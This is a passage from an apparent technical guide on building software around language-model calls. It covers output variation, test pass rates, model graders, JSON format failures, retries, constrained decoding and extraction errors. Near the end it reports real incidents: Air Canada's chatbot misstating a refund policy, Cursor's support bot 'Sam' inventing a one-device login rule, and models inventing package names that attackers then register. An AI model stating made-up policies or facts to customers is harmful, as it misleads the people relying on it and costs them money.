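Programs that still sent a temperature to models that no longer accepted one broke. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the code editor Cursor confirmed that the editor was doing this. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that puts safety checks around model calls, had a similar bug. It set the temperature to 0.001 when it asked a model to check inputs and outputs, to keep the verdicts steady, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned an error. *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* (Pouyanpi, 2025) removed the parameter for those models, and the project adopted the change in January 2026. This fixed the error, but the checks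 on those models now run at the default temperature of 1.

### What variation breaks

*Exact-match tests*, which call a function and compare the result with a stored answer, become unreliable when the same call can give different answers. Programmers run hundreds of these tests automatically before each release. In *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), a study of how developers test software built on language models, one participant found unit tests ineffective for such features because the same input could give different outputs.

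*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the result to *flaky tests*, which pass on one run and fail on the next although the code has not changed. When one fails, the developer cannot tell at first whether the cause is a defect, an unlucky sample, a problem in the environment or some combination.

Small failure rates add up quickly across a test suite. Suppose a suite has 200 tests that call a model, and each passes 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 200 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The suite therefore fails in roughly seven runs out of eight, even when nothing new is wrong. For it to pass 95% of the time, each test could fail only about once in 3,900 runs.

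The same arithmetic applies to calls that feed into one another. If the refund program used five calls in a row, and each gave its usual answer 98% of the time, all five would do so in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵). Atil and colleagues make the same calculation for a dialogue system with four classifiers that are each 95% stable, and get 81%. Real calls are not fully independent, because an unusual answer early on changes the input of every later call and can lead to more unusual answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes the high unreliability that remained at temperature zero to such compounding, over both tokens and conversation turns.

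Variation between calls causes a less visible problem in caches. A cache stores a function's result and returns it when the same arguments come up again. This only saves time for an ordinary function, but for a model call it also means reusing one sampled answer. If the shop's program caches the wrong category for a common complaint, every customer who sends that text gets the wrong treatment until the entry expires, when a new call may return the right category. Two servers with separate caches can keep giving different answers to the same email until one of the entries expires.

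Retries can cause duplicate payments. Suppose the refund program reads an email, pays $40, loses its connection before recording the payment, and starts again from the beginning. Payment systems commonly guard against this with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the program attaches to a payment so that the system can recognize and ignore a repeat. A programmer might build the key from the order number and the amount, which would be safe if the function always returned the same amount. If the second model call returns $45, the key is new and the customer gets both payments. The program can avoid this by saving the model's reply before acting on it, or by building the key from the email's identifier.

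Variation also makes bug reports hard to check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes an experiment with a hosted model at temperature 1. The researchers re-sent three recorded requests byte for byte, with the same seed, and none of the four comparable replies matched the recorded ones. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Four calls is a very small sample, and the researchers could not rule out that some system between them and the hosted model had discarded the seed.

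A developer can get around this by logging each request with its full reply, then using the logged replies to rerun the rest of the program exactly as it ran the first time. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) mentions stored replies as one way to make a program with embedded prompts repeatable. Tests that use stored replies are fast, cheap and consistent, but they check only the code around the model, so they will keep passing if the model starts to answer badly.

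### Repeated runs and pass rates

Rerunning a flaky test when it fails and accepting any pass reduces reported failures, but it also hides real defects. If the test allows three tries, a feature that has got worse and now works only half the time would still pass 87.5% of the time.

A better method is to run each test many times and require a minimum share of passes. The table compares four rules for a suite of 200 tests, assuming that a healthy test passes 99% of the time, a damaged one passes 80% of the time, and all runs are independent.

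| Rule for each test | Model calls for the suite | Chance that all 200 healthy tests pass | Chance that a damaged test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which must pass | 200 | 13% | 80% |
| Up to three tries, one must pass | about 202 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 20 runs, 18 must pass | 4,000 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 runs, 90 must pass | 20,000 | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

Only the last rule does both jobs well, and it needs 100 times as many calls. A team can save money by running the full version only before a release or after a change to the prompt or model.

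A few identical replies are weak evidence that a call will keep giving the same answer. Suzuki points out that five identical replies rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Runs made on one afternoon may also share the same conditions. For every prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs within a day, but for one or two prompts, depending on the route, the verdict changed between the first day and the second. Spreading the runs over several days would catch such changes.

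Averages over many tasks tend to vary less than single replies. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96% across three runs on the same 43 software requirements, although the number of valid test cases changed for ten of them. But some tasks depend on a single result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models carry out one data analysis 480 times, ten for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. Even at temperature zero, some repeats led to different conclusions about the same research question. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times and checking how much the results vary.

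Teams that can still set the temperature to zero may not get more reliable test scores by doing so. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarizes Miller's argument. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples, repeated sampling will reveal that rate. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer nearly every time, so the question counts as fully right or fully wrong and repeating it adds almost no information.

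Temperature can also change the average score. In one true/false example, the score rises from 2/3 with sampling to 3/4 at temperature zero. This happens if, for instance, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. With sampling, it then scores 2/3 on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the likelier answer, so it gets every question right where its chance is above one half, which is three quarters of them. For a product that runs at temperature 1, tests at temperature 1 are more accurate.

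### Checking properties instead of exact text

Repetition helps only if the test can recognize a good reply that it has not seen before. Teams therefore check *properties*, facts that should hold for every acceptable reply. The shop could test its refund function like this:

```
email = "Order 1182 came with a broken mug. Please refund the $12."
passes = 0
repeat 100 times:
    result = read_email(email)
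    if result.category == "refund"
       and result.order_number == "1182"
       and result.refund_amount == 12:
        passes = passes + 1
assert passes >= 90
```

The test ignores spacing, the order of the fields and anything else the model adds, as long as the program can still read the reply. In a test, the programmer knows the right amount and can require the reply to match it. When the right value is unknown, the test can still check a looser condition, such as whether the refund is no larger than the price paid.

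*Metamorphic testing* compares the replies to two versions of an input, so it doesn't need a known answer. For example, adding "Sent from my phone" to the end of an email should not change the order number the model extracts, and translating the email should not change the category it assigns. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends checks like these for agents, whose runs may differ in wording and in the steps they take.

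Measurements support the idea that a reply's properties vary less than its exact text. Atil and colleagues found that, on one set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions but wrote identical text for only 36.8%. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), researchers asked models for the same piece of code 50 times and counted how many of its tests each reply preserved. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six different versions of one file, and all six preserved the same number of tests.

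A property check can miss important variation if it tests the wrong property. In Suzuki's study, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict every time on 59 of 70 prompts, but cited the same passages on only 47. A regulator who has to follow the evidence needs the passages as well as the verdict. On college mathematics, GPT-4o's chosen options varied on half of the questions, so even a perfect property check would have failed often. Those failures would have been justified, because the model was answering some of those questions wrongly part of the time.

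### Models as graders

Some qualities are hard to check with code, such as whether a reply is polite or a summary leaves out something important. For these, many teams ask a second model to grade the first one's reply. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) proposes automatic checks before each release of a model-based application. It notes that exact assertions are nearly impossible for such software and cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as work on using models to judge open-ended conversation.

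A model grader is another model call, so its verdicts vary too. Suzuki's experiment in effect tested this by having each model judge whether a document met a stated requirement. The chance that two runs on the same prompt gave different verdicts ranged from zero to about 14%, depending on the service. Asking the model to reason less increased the variation in seven of the eight services that allowed it. Through OpenAI's own service, the number of prompts on which GPT-6 Luna changed its verdict rose from 14 to 42 of 70.

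Asking the grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this random variation. It does not correct consistent mistakes, such as a bias toward long answers, because they recur in every run. Suzuki did not measure whether the verdicts were right.

Consistent mistakes also distort pass rates. Suppose that a grader accepts 95% of good replies and, wrongly, 20% of bad ones. If 90% of the replies are good, the grader reports a pass rate of

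0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 87.5%

If the share of good replies drops from 90% to 80%, the rate reported by the grader drops from 87.5% to 80%. The measured drop is 7.5 points instead of 10, so a team that allows a drop of 8 points before it blocks a release would let this one through. The measured drop gets smaller as the gap between the grader's acceptance rates for good and bad replies narrows. If the grader accepted 60% of bad replies, the measured drop would be only 3.5 points.

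To find those two rates, people have to label some replies by hand and compare their labels with the grader's. The labelled set needs many known failures, which a team can collect from customer complaints and from replies that its other checks rejected. A random sample is a poor choice because it may contain too few failures. If only 5% of replies are bad, 100 random ones will include about five bad replies, and the estimate of how often the grader accepts bad replies will depend on those five.

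## What happens when a program cannot parse the reply?

Line 5 of the refund function passes the model's reply to a JSON parser, and line 10 then looks up a category in the result. Either step can fail. The parser stops with an error if the text is not valid JSON, for example because a closing brace is missing. Valid JSON may still not fit the program's schema, because a field is missing, has the wrong type or exceeds a limit. If the refund amount is missing, for example, the reply parses without error, and the program fails only when it tries to read the amount.

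Format failures can be far more common than service errors. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) reports 523 unparseable replies, 100 schema violations and 19 service errors in 15,552 requests. Failure rates depend heavily on the model. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), 19 of 21 models returned invalid JSON less than 2% of the time, but GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, did so in 13.2% of 5,000 replies.

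### Replies in the wrong format

Models often put code in a *fence*, a line of three backticks above and below it. A chat window displays fenced text as a box, but a JSON parser stops at the first backtick. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave Google's Gemma 2 9B 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set, with a short prompt asking for a JSON object. The model fenced every reply, so a strict parser could read none of them, although 88.4% of its answers were right. GPT-4o also fenced every reply, and 95.7% of its answers were right.

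Some replies open with a conversational sentence, and others return the schema, which describes the fields, instead of filling in the fields. Verma found that GPT-4o returned the schema on 29 of 70 first attempts at one task. A returned schema is valid JSON, so a program that checks only the syntax accepts it.

Characters inside a field can also break the format. Galeone and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B write answers in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics whose commands start with a backslash. JSON also uses the backslash, to introduce special characters, and allows only a few letters after it. A parser therefore rejects `\sqrt`. It accepts `\frac` but reads the first two characters as a page break, which damages the answer without causing an error. Of the replies, 47.4% were valid JSON. A new prompt that asked for plain text such as "sqrt(5)" raised this to 77.9%.

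h2oGPT, an open-source program for working with documents, had several of these faults at once. Its finance module expects JSON, but Shao and colleagues found that GPT-3 sometimes returned a tuple, a list of values in round brackets that Python understands and JSON does not. The module then failed to decode the reply. Other replies passed the decoder but lacked required keys, left out the dollar sign or gave the time in the wrong format.

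The same problem arises when the reply is a program. DB-GPT turns a user's question into SQL and sends it to a database, which has its own parser. Shao and colleagues ran it on 1,534 requests, and 24% of the resulting queries, about 370, had syntax errors. DB-GPT showed the user a generic error message and did not try to fix the query. Simple rules, or a second request that included the database's error message, could repair 26.9% of the faulty queries. That is about 100 queries, which would still leave more than one request in six without a working query.

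### Replies that stop early, refuse or come back empty

Other failures come from how a reply ends. Providers use a status field to report why the reply ended, but a program that never reads the field gets only broken or missing data.

When a reply stops at its token limit, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the stop reason as "max_tokens", and OpenAI's equivalent is "length". *templar* (2026), a study of templates for radiology reports, examined 409 replies from models on local machines. Even with code fences and reasoning text removed, 115 still failed to parse, mostly because they stopped too soon. The parser's error messages could be misleading. When a model abandoned one JSON object in the middle of a string and started another, the parser reported an invalid control character.

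Leaving the token limit unset does not always help. *templar* reports that four of the five Doubao Seed models tested without a limit were still cut off, after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens. Models that reason before they answer can also use up the limit before they write any data. A developer on OpenAI's community forum reports that GPT-5 mini used most of an 8,000-token limit on reasoning and web searches, so the JSON never arrived in full.

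Programs can easily mistake refusals for successes. When Claude's safety classifiers decline a request, Anthropic's API returns HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, with the stop reason "refusal". OpenAI puts the refusal text in a separate field, and in the example in its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the finish reason is "stop", the same as for a complete answer. Code that checks only the finish reason will then look for data that isn't there.

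Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and the normal stop reason "end_turn". According to Anthropic, this typically happens after a *tool result*, the text a program sends back after running a function the model requested. One cause is the program adding its own text immediately after the result. Sending the empty reply back unchanged does not help, because the model has already ended its turn.

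### Nine models with the schema in the prompt

Verma's study measures how often these failures occur when a program relies on the prompt alone. It covers 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each run answered one question in three steps. The model first named the people, places and organizations involved, then listed facts about them, then wrote an answer with a confidence score. The questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

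Each step's prompt contained that step's own schema and an instruction to return only JSON, with no code fences. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, then tested the reply. If the reply failed, the program sent the error message back to the model and retried, up to three times.

Of the 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and the failure rate without it is 9.3%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how a typical model performs. Among first attempts, before any error message, 75.7% passed.

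| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common failure | Its share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Schema echoed back | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Field too long | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier breaks its pattern | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier breaks its pattern | 85.7% |
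| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Field too long | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier breaks its pattern | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier breaks its pattern | 88.9% |

The table leaves out 633 attempts in which Verma tried looser schemas. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates but for different reasons, so a fix for one would do little for the others. Newer models are not uniformly better, since Sonnet 5 wrapped its replies in code fences and the older Sonnet 4.6 never did.

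Some rejected replies were sensible. A GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an entity named after a street address, but identifiers had to start with a lower-case letter. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. All 18 of its length failures passed when Verma checked the same stored replies against higher limits.

Code fences accounted for 681 of the 1,126 failures. A few lines of code can remove a fence, but only 327 of the 681 replies (48.0%) passed without their fences. The others had a second fault, nearly always a field that was too long. Two models used fences, and removing them fixed 90% of Sonnet 5's fenced replies but only 45% of Haiku 4.5's.

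Verma wrote the schemas, and stricter or looser ones would give different numbers. A program sorted the failures into types. Verma labeled 100 of them blind and agreed with the program on 69. The disagreements came mainly from over-long fields, which are hard to spot by eye.

### What a retry repairs

Programmers often justify retries with a simple calculation. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability pⁿ. At Haiku 4.5's failure rate of 66.1%, four attempts would all fail about 19% of the time (0.661⁴).

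The model's actual record looks quite different. The totals in Verma's data give these counts for each attempt:

| Attempt | Requests | Passed | Failed | Reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | 0 | 475 | All fenced |
| Second | 475 | 240 | 235 | 165 fenced |
| Third | 235 | 91 | 144 | All too long |
| Fourth | 144 | 120 | 24 | All too long |

Retries eventually fixed 451 of the 475 failures, leaving 24 (5%). The calculation wrongly assumes a constant chance of failure. Every first attempt failed, so 475 new attempts under the same conditions would probably have failed too. The second attempts did better because each request included the rejected reply and an error message.

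In the last 24 cases, by contrast, the same field was over its length limit in all four replies, so repeating the request did not help. Code fences also hid the fault, because the parser stopped at the backtick before checking field lengths, and its error message did not include the length limit. In 23 of these cases, the first two replies were both fenced, so the program first reported the length error after the third reply, which left the model one attempt to correct it.

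Retries also cost money. Haiku 4.5 completed 142 of its 166 runs, and Verma counted 9.36 attempts per completed run. Three would have been enough if every reply had passed.

Some failures will recur until the program changes something. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for controlling electron microscopes, capped replies at 1,024 tokens. GPT-5 mini used so much of that on reasoning that its JSON came out incomplete, and every retry ended the same way. The remedy depends on the failure:

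| Failure | How a program can recognize it | What to change before trying again |
|---|---|---|
| Reply cut off | Stop reason "max_tokens" (Anthropic) or "length" (OpenAI) | Raise the token limit |
| Refusal | Stop reason "refusal" (Anthropic) or text in the refusal field (OpenAI) | Use another model or ask a person |
| Empty reply | Normal stop reason but no content | Remove text added after the tool result, or add a new message asking the model to continue |
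| Broken schema | A validator rejects the reply | Include the specific error in the new request |

A program also needs a rule for when the last retry fails. The code behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a simulation of agents that choose between options, substitutes the choice "GREEN" after ten failures. The model in the main experiments never triggered this rule, but with a less reliable model, parse failures would have appeared in the results as cooperative or uncooperative choices that no agent had made. A refund program can instead *fail closed*, paying nothing and leaving the email for a person to handle.

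### Blocking invalid tokens

A provider can prevent many format failures while the model is still writing. *Constrained decoding* blocks, at each step of generation, any token that would break the required format. Software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may follow which. After every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next. It gives each allowed token a mask value m of 1 and every other token 0, and rescales the model's probabilities:

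p′_i = m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j

Suppose the model begins the refund reply with a 55% chance of "Here", a 25% chance of a code fence and a 20% chance of an opening brace. A JSON object must begin with a brace, so the software blocks the other two and the brace's chance rises to 100%. When the reply reaches the category field, the software likewise allows only tokens that spell one of the listed categories.

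Providers offer schema enforcement as *structured output*. OpenAI also has an older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but does not enforce a schema. Anthropic added structured output in November 2025 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025) and made it generally available in February 2026.

Both companies warn that, despite the guarantee, a refusal or a token limit can still produce text that does not fit the schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude may also change the capitalization of a value from a fixed list. If the shop's categories include "Product quality", the reply might contain "Product Quality", with no error and a normal stop reason. An exact comparison would then find no match, so Anthropic advises programmers to ignore case when comparing values.

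A schema also cannot express every rule a validator checks, such as "no more than the customer paid", which depends on the shop's records. When the input does not suit the task, the model can invent values to fill every field. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* recommends telling the model what to return in that case, such as empty fields.

### Which schemas work where

Providers support different parts of JSON Schema, the common language for describing JSON data. OpenAI can enforce minimum and maximum values for numbers during generation. Anthropic does not enforce these or string lengths. Its Python library removes such limits from the schema, writes them into the field's description and checks the reply afterwards. The over-long fields that made Haiku 4.5 fail in Verma's study could therefore still occur with Anthropic's structured output switched on. Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists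 text patterns and several ways of combining schemas as unsupported.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tests six systems on most of them. It counts a schema as covered if the system accepts it and the model's reply then fits it.

| System | Function calls | GitHub schemas, 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
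| Prompt only | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

The first five rows use a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the last two use the providers' own models, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Geng and colleagues published the benchmark through the code repository of Guidance, the project that came out best in it. The provider figures are also old. Google has since extended its support to all current Gemini models, according to its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

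OpenAI's low scores came mostly from schemas it rejected. When it accepted a schema, 92% to 100% of replies matched it, depending on the collection. A rejection produces an error that developers see while building the program. Accepting a schema but enforcing only part of it is riskier, because the faulty reply arrives later and without warning. Geng and colleagues tested for this with an official test suite covering 45 categories. XGrammar accepted invalid data in 38 categories and Guidance in one. But XGrammar also had the fewest schemas that failed to compile, with errors in three categories, compared with 42 for Outlines.

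### Costs in speed and accuracy

The extra work at each token can slow a model down, but good software avoids most of the delay. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp's grammar, and 30 to 47 with Outlines. Guidance took only 6 to 9, because it fills in tokens that the schema already determines, such as field names, without running the model. Preparing a new schema also takes time, between three and eight seconds with Outlines. Anthropic also prepares a schema on first use, then keeps the result for 24 hours after the last request.

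Galeone and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. In their tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain request. Accuracy often fell too. The next table shows how many of the GSM8K replies were both correct and valid JSON.

| Model | Short prompt asking for JSON | Constrained decoding, no prompt | Constrained decoding with a prompt | Optimized prompt |
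|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

Constraints helped Gemma 2, whose code fences had made every reply impossible to parse, but badly hurt Qwen 2.5. On the same mathematics problems, Geng and colleagues instead found that constraints raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the software.

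Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues used prompts written for the task and gave the model a field for its reasoning before the answer. Galeone and colleagues left the format instructions out of both constrained conditions, so the software forced the model to write JSON that the prompt hadn't asked for. With constrained decoding alone, more than half of Gemma 2's replies were exact duplicates, which suggests that generation had failed badly. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in its JSON mode, where a model that isn't told to write JSON may produce endless blank space. Anthropic avoids this by automatically adding a description of the format to the prompt.

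Blocking a token can also change an answer directly. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000". If the format forbids the comma, the model has to continue from "89" without it and may end up with "890000".

The optimized prompts came from AloLab, a tool that Galeone and colleagues developed at their company, Alomana. It tests a prompt, has a stronger model study the failures, and rewrites the prompt over several rounds. For Gemma 2, a ban on code fences raised the share of usable, correct replies from zero to about 80% in one round. Such a ban does not always work. In Verma's study, Haiku 4.5 used fences on every first attempt although the prompt forbade them.

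### Practices for reading replies

Verma's data support three practices for programs that check replies themselves. The first is to remove any fence, check the reply again and record any remaining faults, because more than half of the fenced replies in the study had another fault.

Developers should keep length limits separate from text patterns and measure typical replies before setting those limits. Verma's identifier pattern barred leading digits and also capped the length at 31 characters. When identifiers from two GPT-5.6 models failed to match, the error did not show which rule they had broken. Loosening the pattern to allow leading digits removed those errors, but some identifiers were still too long.

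Developers should also report failures by type and by model, including faults hidden by a code fence. In a small trial, Verma added examples of correct and incorrect replies to Haiku 4.5's prompt. Fences fell from 49.0% of attempts to 25.0%, while rejections for length rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. That rise does not show that the new prompt caused longer replies, because the share of over-long replies, including those hidden by fences, was 37.8% before and 36.9% after.

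A version of the refund function that follows this advice, and the providers' advice on stop reasons, might look like this:

```
 1  function read_email(text):
 2      request = instructions + schema + text
 3      limit = 1000
 4      repeat up to 4 times:
 5          reply = call_model("shop-model", request, limit)
 6          if reply is a refusal: stop repeating
 7          if reply reached the limit:
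 8              limit = limit * 2
 9              try again
10          data = remove_fence(reply.text)
11          errors = validate(data, schema)
12          log(reply.text, errors)
13          if errors is empty: return parse_json(data)
14          request = request + reply.text + errors
15      send_to_person(text)
16      return nothing
```

Line 14 contains the only practice that Verma proposes but did not test, which is building the retry message from the faults inside the fence. This lets the program report an over-long field after the first reply. In Verma's runs, 354 of 1,101 retry messages (32.2%) mentioned only a parse error although the fenced data also broke the schema. Haiku 4.5's fourth attempts give some evidence that naming the fault helps, since each followed a message about length and 120 of 144 passed. But Verma never retried without an error message, so the extra attempt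 may explain some of those passes. In at least one case, naming the fault did not help, and GPT-4o mini used up all its retries on an identifier although every message stated the required pattern.

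## What happens when the reply is well formed but wrong?

Even when the shop's program can read nearly every reply, the refund amount may still be wrong. A schema can require `refund_amount` to be a number above zero, and a validator can check that from the reply alone. Whether the amount is right depends on what the customer wrote, what they paid and what the shop's rules allow, none of which is in the reply. If a customer asks for $12 back and the model returns 21, the validator will accept 21 just as it would accept 12.

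A programmer can put some knowledge into the schema, for example by listing every dish on a menu as an allowed value. That stops the model from ordering a dish that isn't on the menu, but the model can still order one the customer didn't ask for.

### Restaurant orders that fit the schema

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured this gap with OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant orders for a menu of seven items. The model has to turn a customer's sentence into a JSON object that lists the items, any dietary limits, and a status (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety). Li worked out the correct object for each order in advance, so ordinary code can grade the replies.

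Four open-weight models received every order twice at temperature zero, for a total of 2,400 calls. In one run the schema appeared only in the prompt, and in the other the provider also enforced it. An order counted as correct only if the status, items, quantities, sizes, changes and dietary limits all matched exactly. Li separately counted orders that a model accepted but should not have, such as a dish containing the customer's allergen.

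| Model | Fits schema, prompt only | Exactly right, prompt only | Exactly right, schema enforced | Wrongly accepted, prompt only | Wrongly accepted, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

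With enforcement on, all models' replies fitted the schema. The share of correct orders barely changed, and the small drop for GPT-OSS 120B could be due to chance. Enforcement reduced wrong acceptances by 5.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 for Gemma 2, but most of them remained.

Gemma's 41.7% understates how badly it did, because it is a share of all 300 orders and only 120 of them called for a refusal or a question. The figure corresponds to 125 orders, and at most eight of these can have come from outside that group, so Gemma accepted at least 117 of the 120 orders it should have stopped.

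GPT-OSS 120B's failures were much milder. It got 56 orders wrong with the schema enforced, but it chose the wrong status in only about four of them and never accepted an unsafe order. In 19 of the 56, the customer's diet ruled out the dish they had asked for. The model nearly always declined to accept these orders, but it was marked wrong for details such as how it recorded the dietary limit. Li's scoring is deliberately strict because a program would execute the object as it stands, but this means a forgotten default size counts as much as a wrong dish.

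Qwen3 got two of the sample orders wrong in different ways. One customer wrote "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and it returned an accepted order of fries with cheese sauce. Another asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", and it returned two bowls, both with avocado. The restaurant could catch the first error by comparing the ingredients with the customer's allergy. Checking the order against the menu would not catch the second, because the restaurant sells vegan bowls with avocado and people do order two of them.

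Li wrote the orders from templates, and all four models are well behind the best ones now on sale, so the percentages don't predict how often a real restaurant's system would fail.

### Wrong values in large models

*The Structured Output Benchmark* tests larger models on a different task, copying facts from a source into fields. Its main part has 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with its own schema. The median of 21 models fitted the schema in 97.5% of replies, but the best model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values exactly right.

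Sixteen models' replies fitted the schema more than 97% of the time, but 17–25% of their values were wrong. The benchmark's written summary gives the range as 17–31%, but the 31% is for GPT-OSS 20B, whose replies fitted the schema only 85.8% of the time.

Part of the error rate comes from the scoring. The benchmark compares values character by character, so "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", as does a book number without the prefix "ISBN:". A reply that breaks the schema scores zero on every value. Other errors are real and would be hard to spot. In one meeting transcript, the speakers set a product's target market at ages 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

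Scores were lower on longer and messier sources. The best score was 67.2% on text extracted from PDFs and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which averaged more than 7,000 tokens. In a trial with three models on the transcripts, schema enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The transcript score is probably too low, because correct items in a different order count as wrong, and a list of a meeting's action items has no obvious order.

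### From wrong fields to wrong records

A program usually needs the whole record to be right. If each field is right 83% of the time and errors are independent, a record with ten fields is fully right with probability

0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

so about one record in six is clean. If the errors all fell in the same few records, 83% would be clean.

Real errors cluster, so the true figure tends to fall between those two. They cluster partly because some sources are harder than others. Suppose that half the records are easy, with 99% of fields right, and half are hard, with 67% right. The average is still 83%, but now about 46% of the ten-field records are fully right, nearly all of them easy ones. Fields also depend on each other. A model that mistakes one film director for another will probably get the name, nationality and birth year all wrong, and one missing item at the start of a list shifts every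 later item out of place.

The benchmark's results fit this pattern. GLM-4.7 returned 52.6% of its Wikipedia records without error. The median schema has four fields. If errors were independent, about 47% of records with four fields would be error-free, and fewer where a field holds a list of several values.

The clustering of errors within records helps the shop in one way, because a person who finds one wrong field has good reason to check the rest of the record.

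### False statements that reached customers

When the reply is a sentence for a customer, the program has no separate field to check against other data. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after the trip.

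Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 (Canadian), applied within the 90 days and got nothing. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

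Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Either way, nobody had compared its answers with the policy page it linked to.

In April 2025, the support bot for the code editor Cursor told users about a policy that did not exist. Users were being logged out when they switched between devices, and some who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam", which Fortune describes as an AI-powered bot. It said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, and eWeek quotes it as calling one device per subscription "a core security feature". Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records reports of cancelled subscriptions, but not how many.

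The email read like any other support reply, and no step between the model and the customer checked that the policy existed. A program can add such a check by having the model return a policy's identifier, which ordinary code uses to look up and send the approved text. "Sam" would have had no identifier to return for a one-device rule. The model might still pick a policy that doesn't apply, but the customer would at least read a real one.

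### Invented package names

Programmers build on *packages*, bundles of other people's code that a single command downloads from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes include packages that don't exist. At first, the installation stops with an error because the registry has nothing under that name. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name. Once somebody does, the same command succeeds and runs whatever that person uploaded. Registering such names to spread malicious code is called *slopsquatting*.

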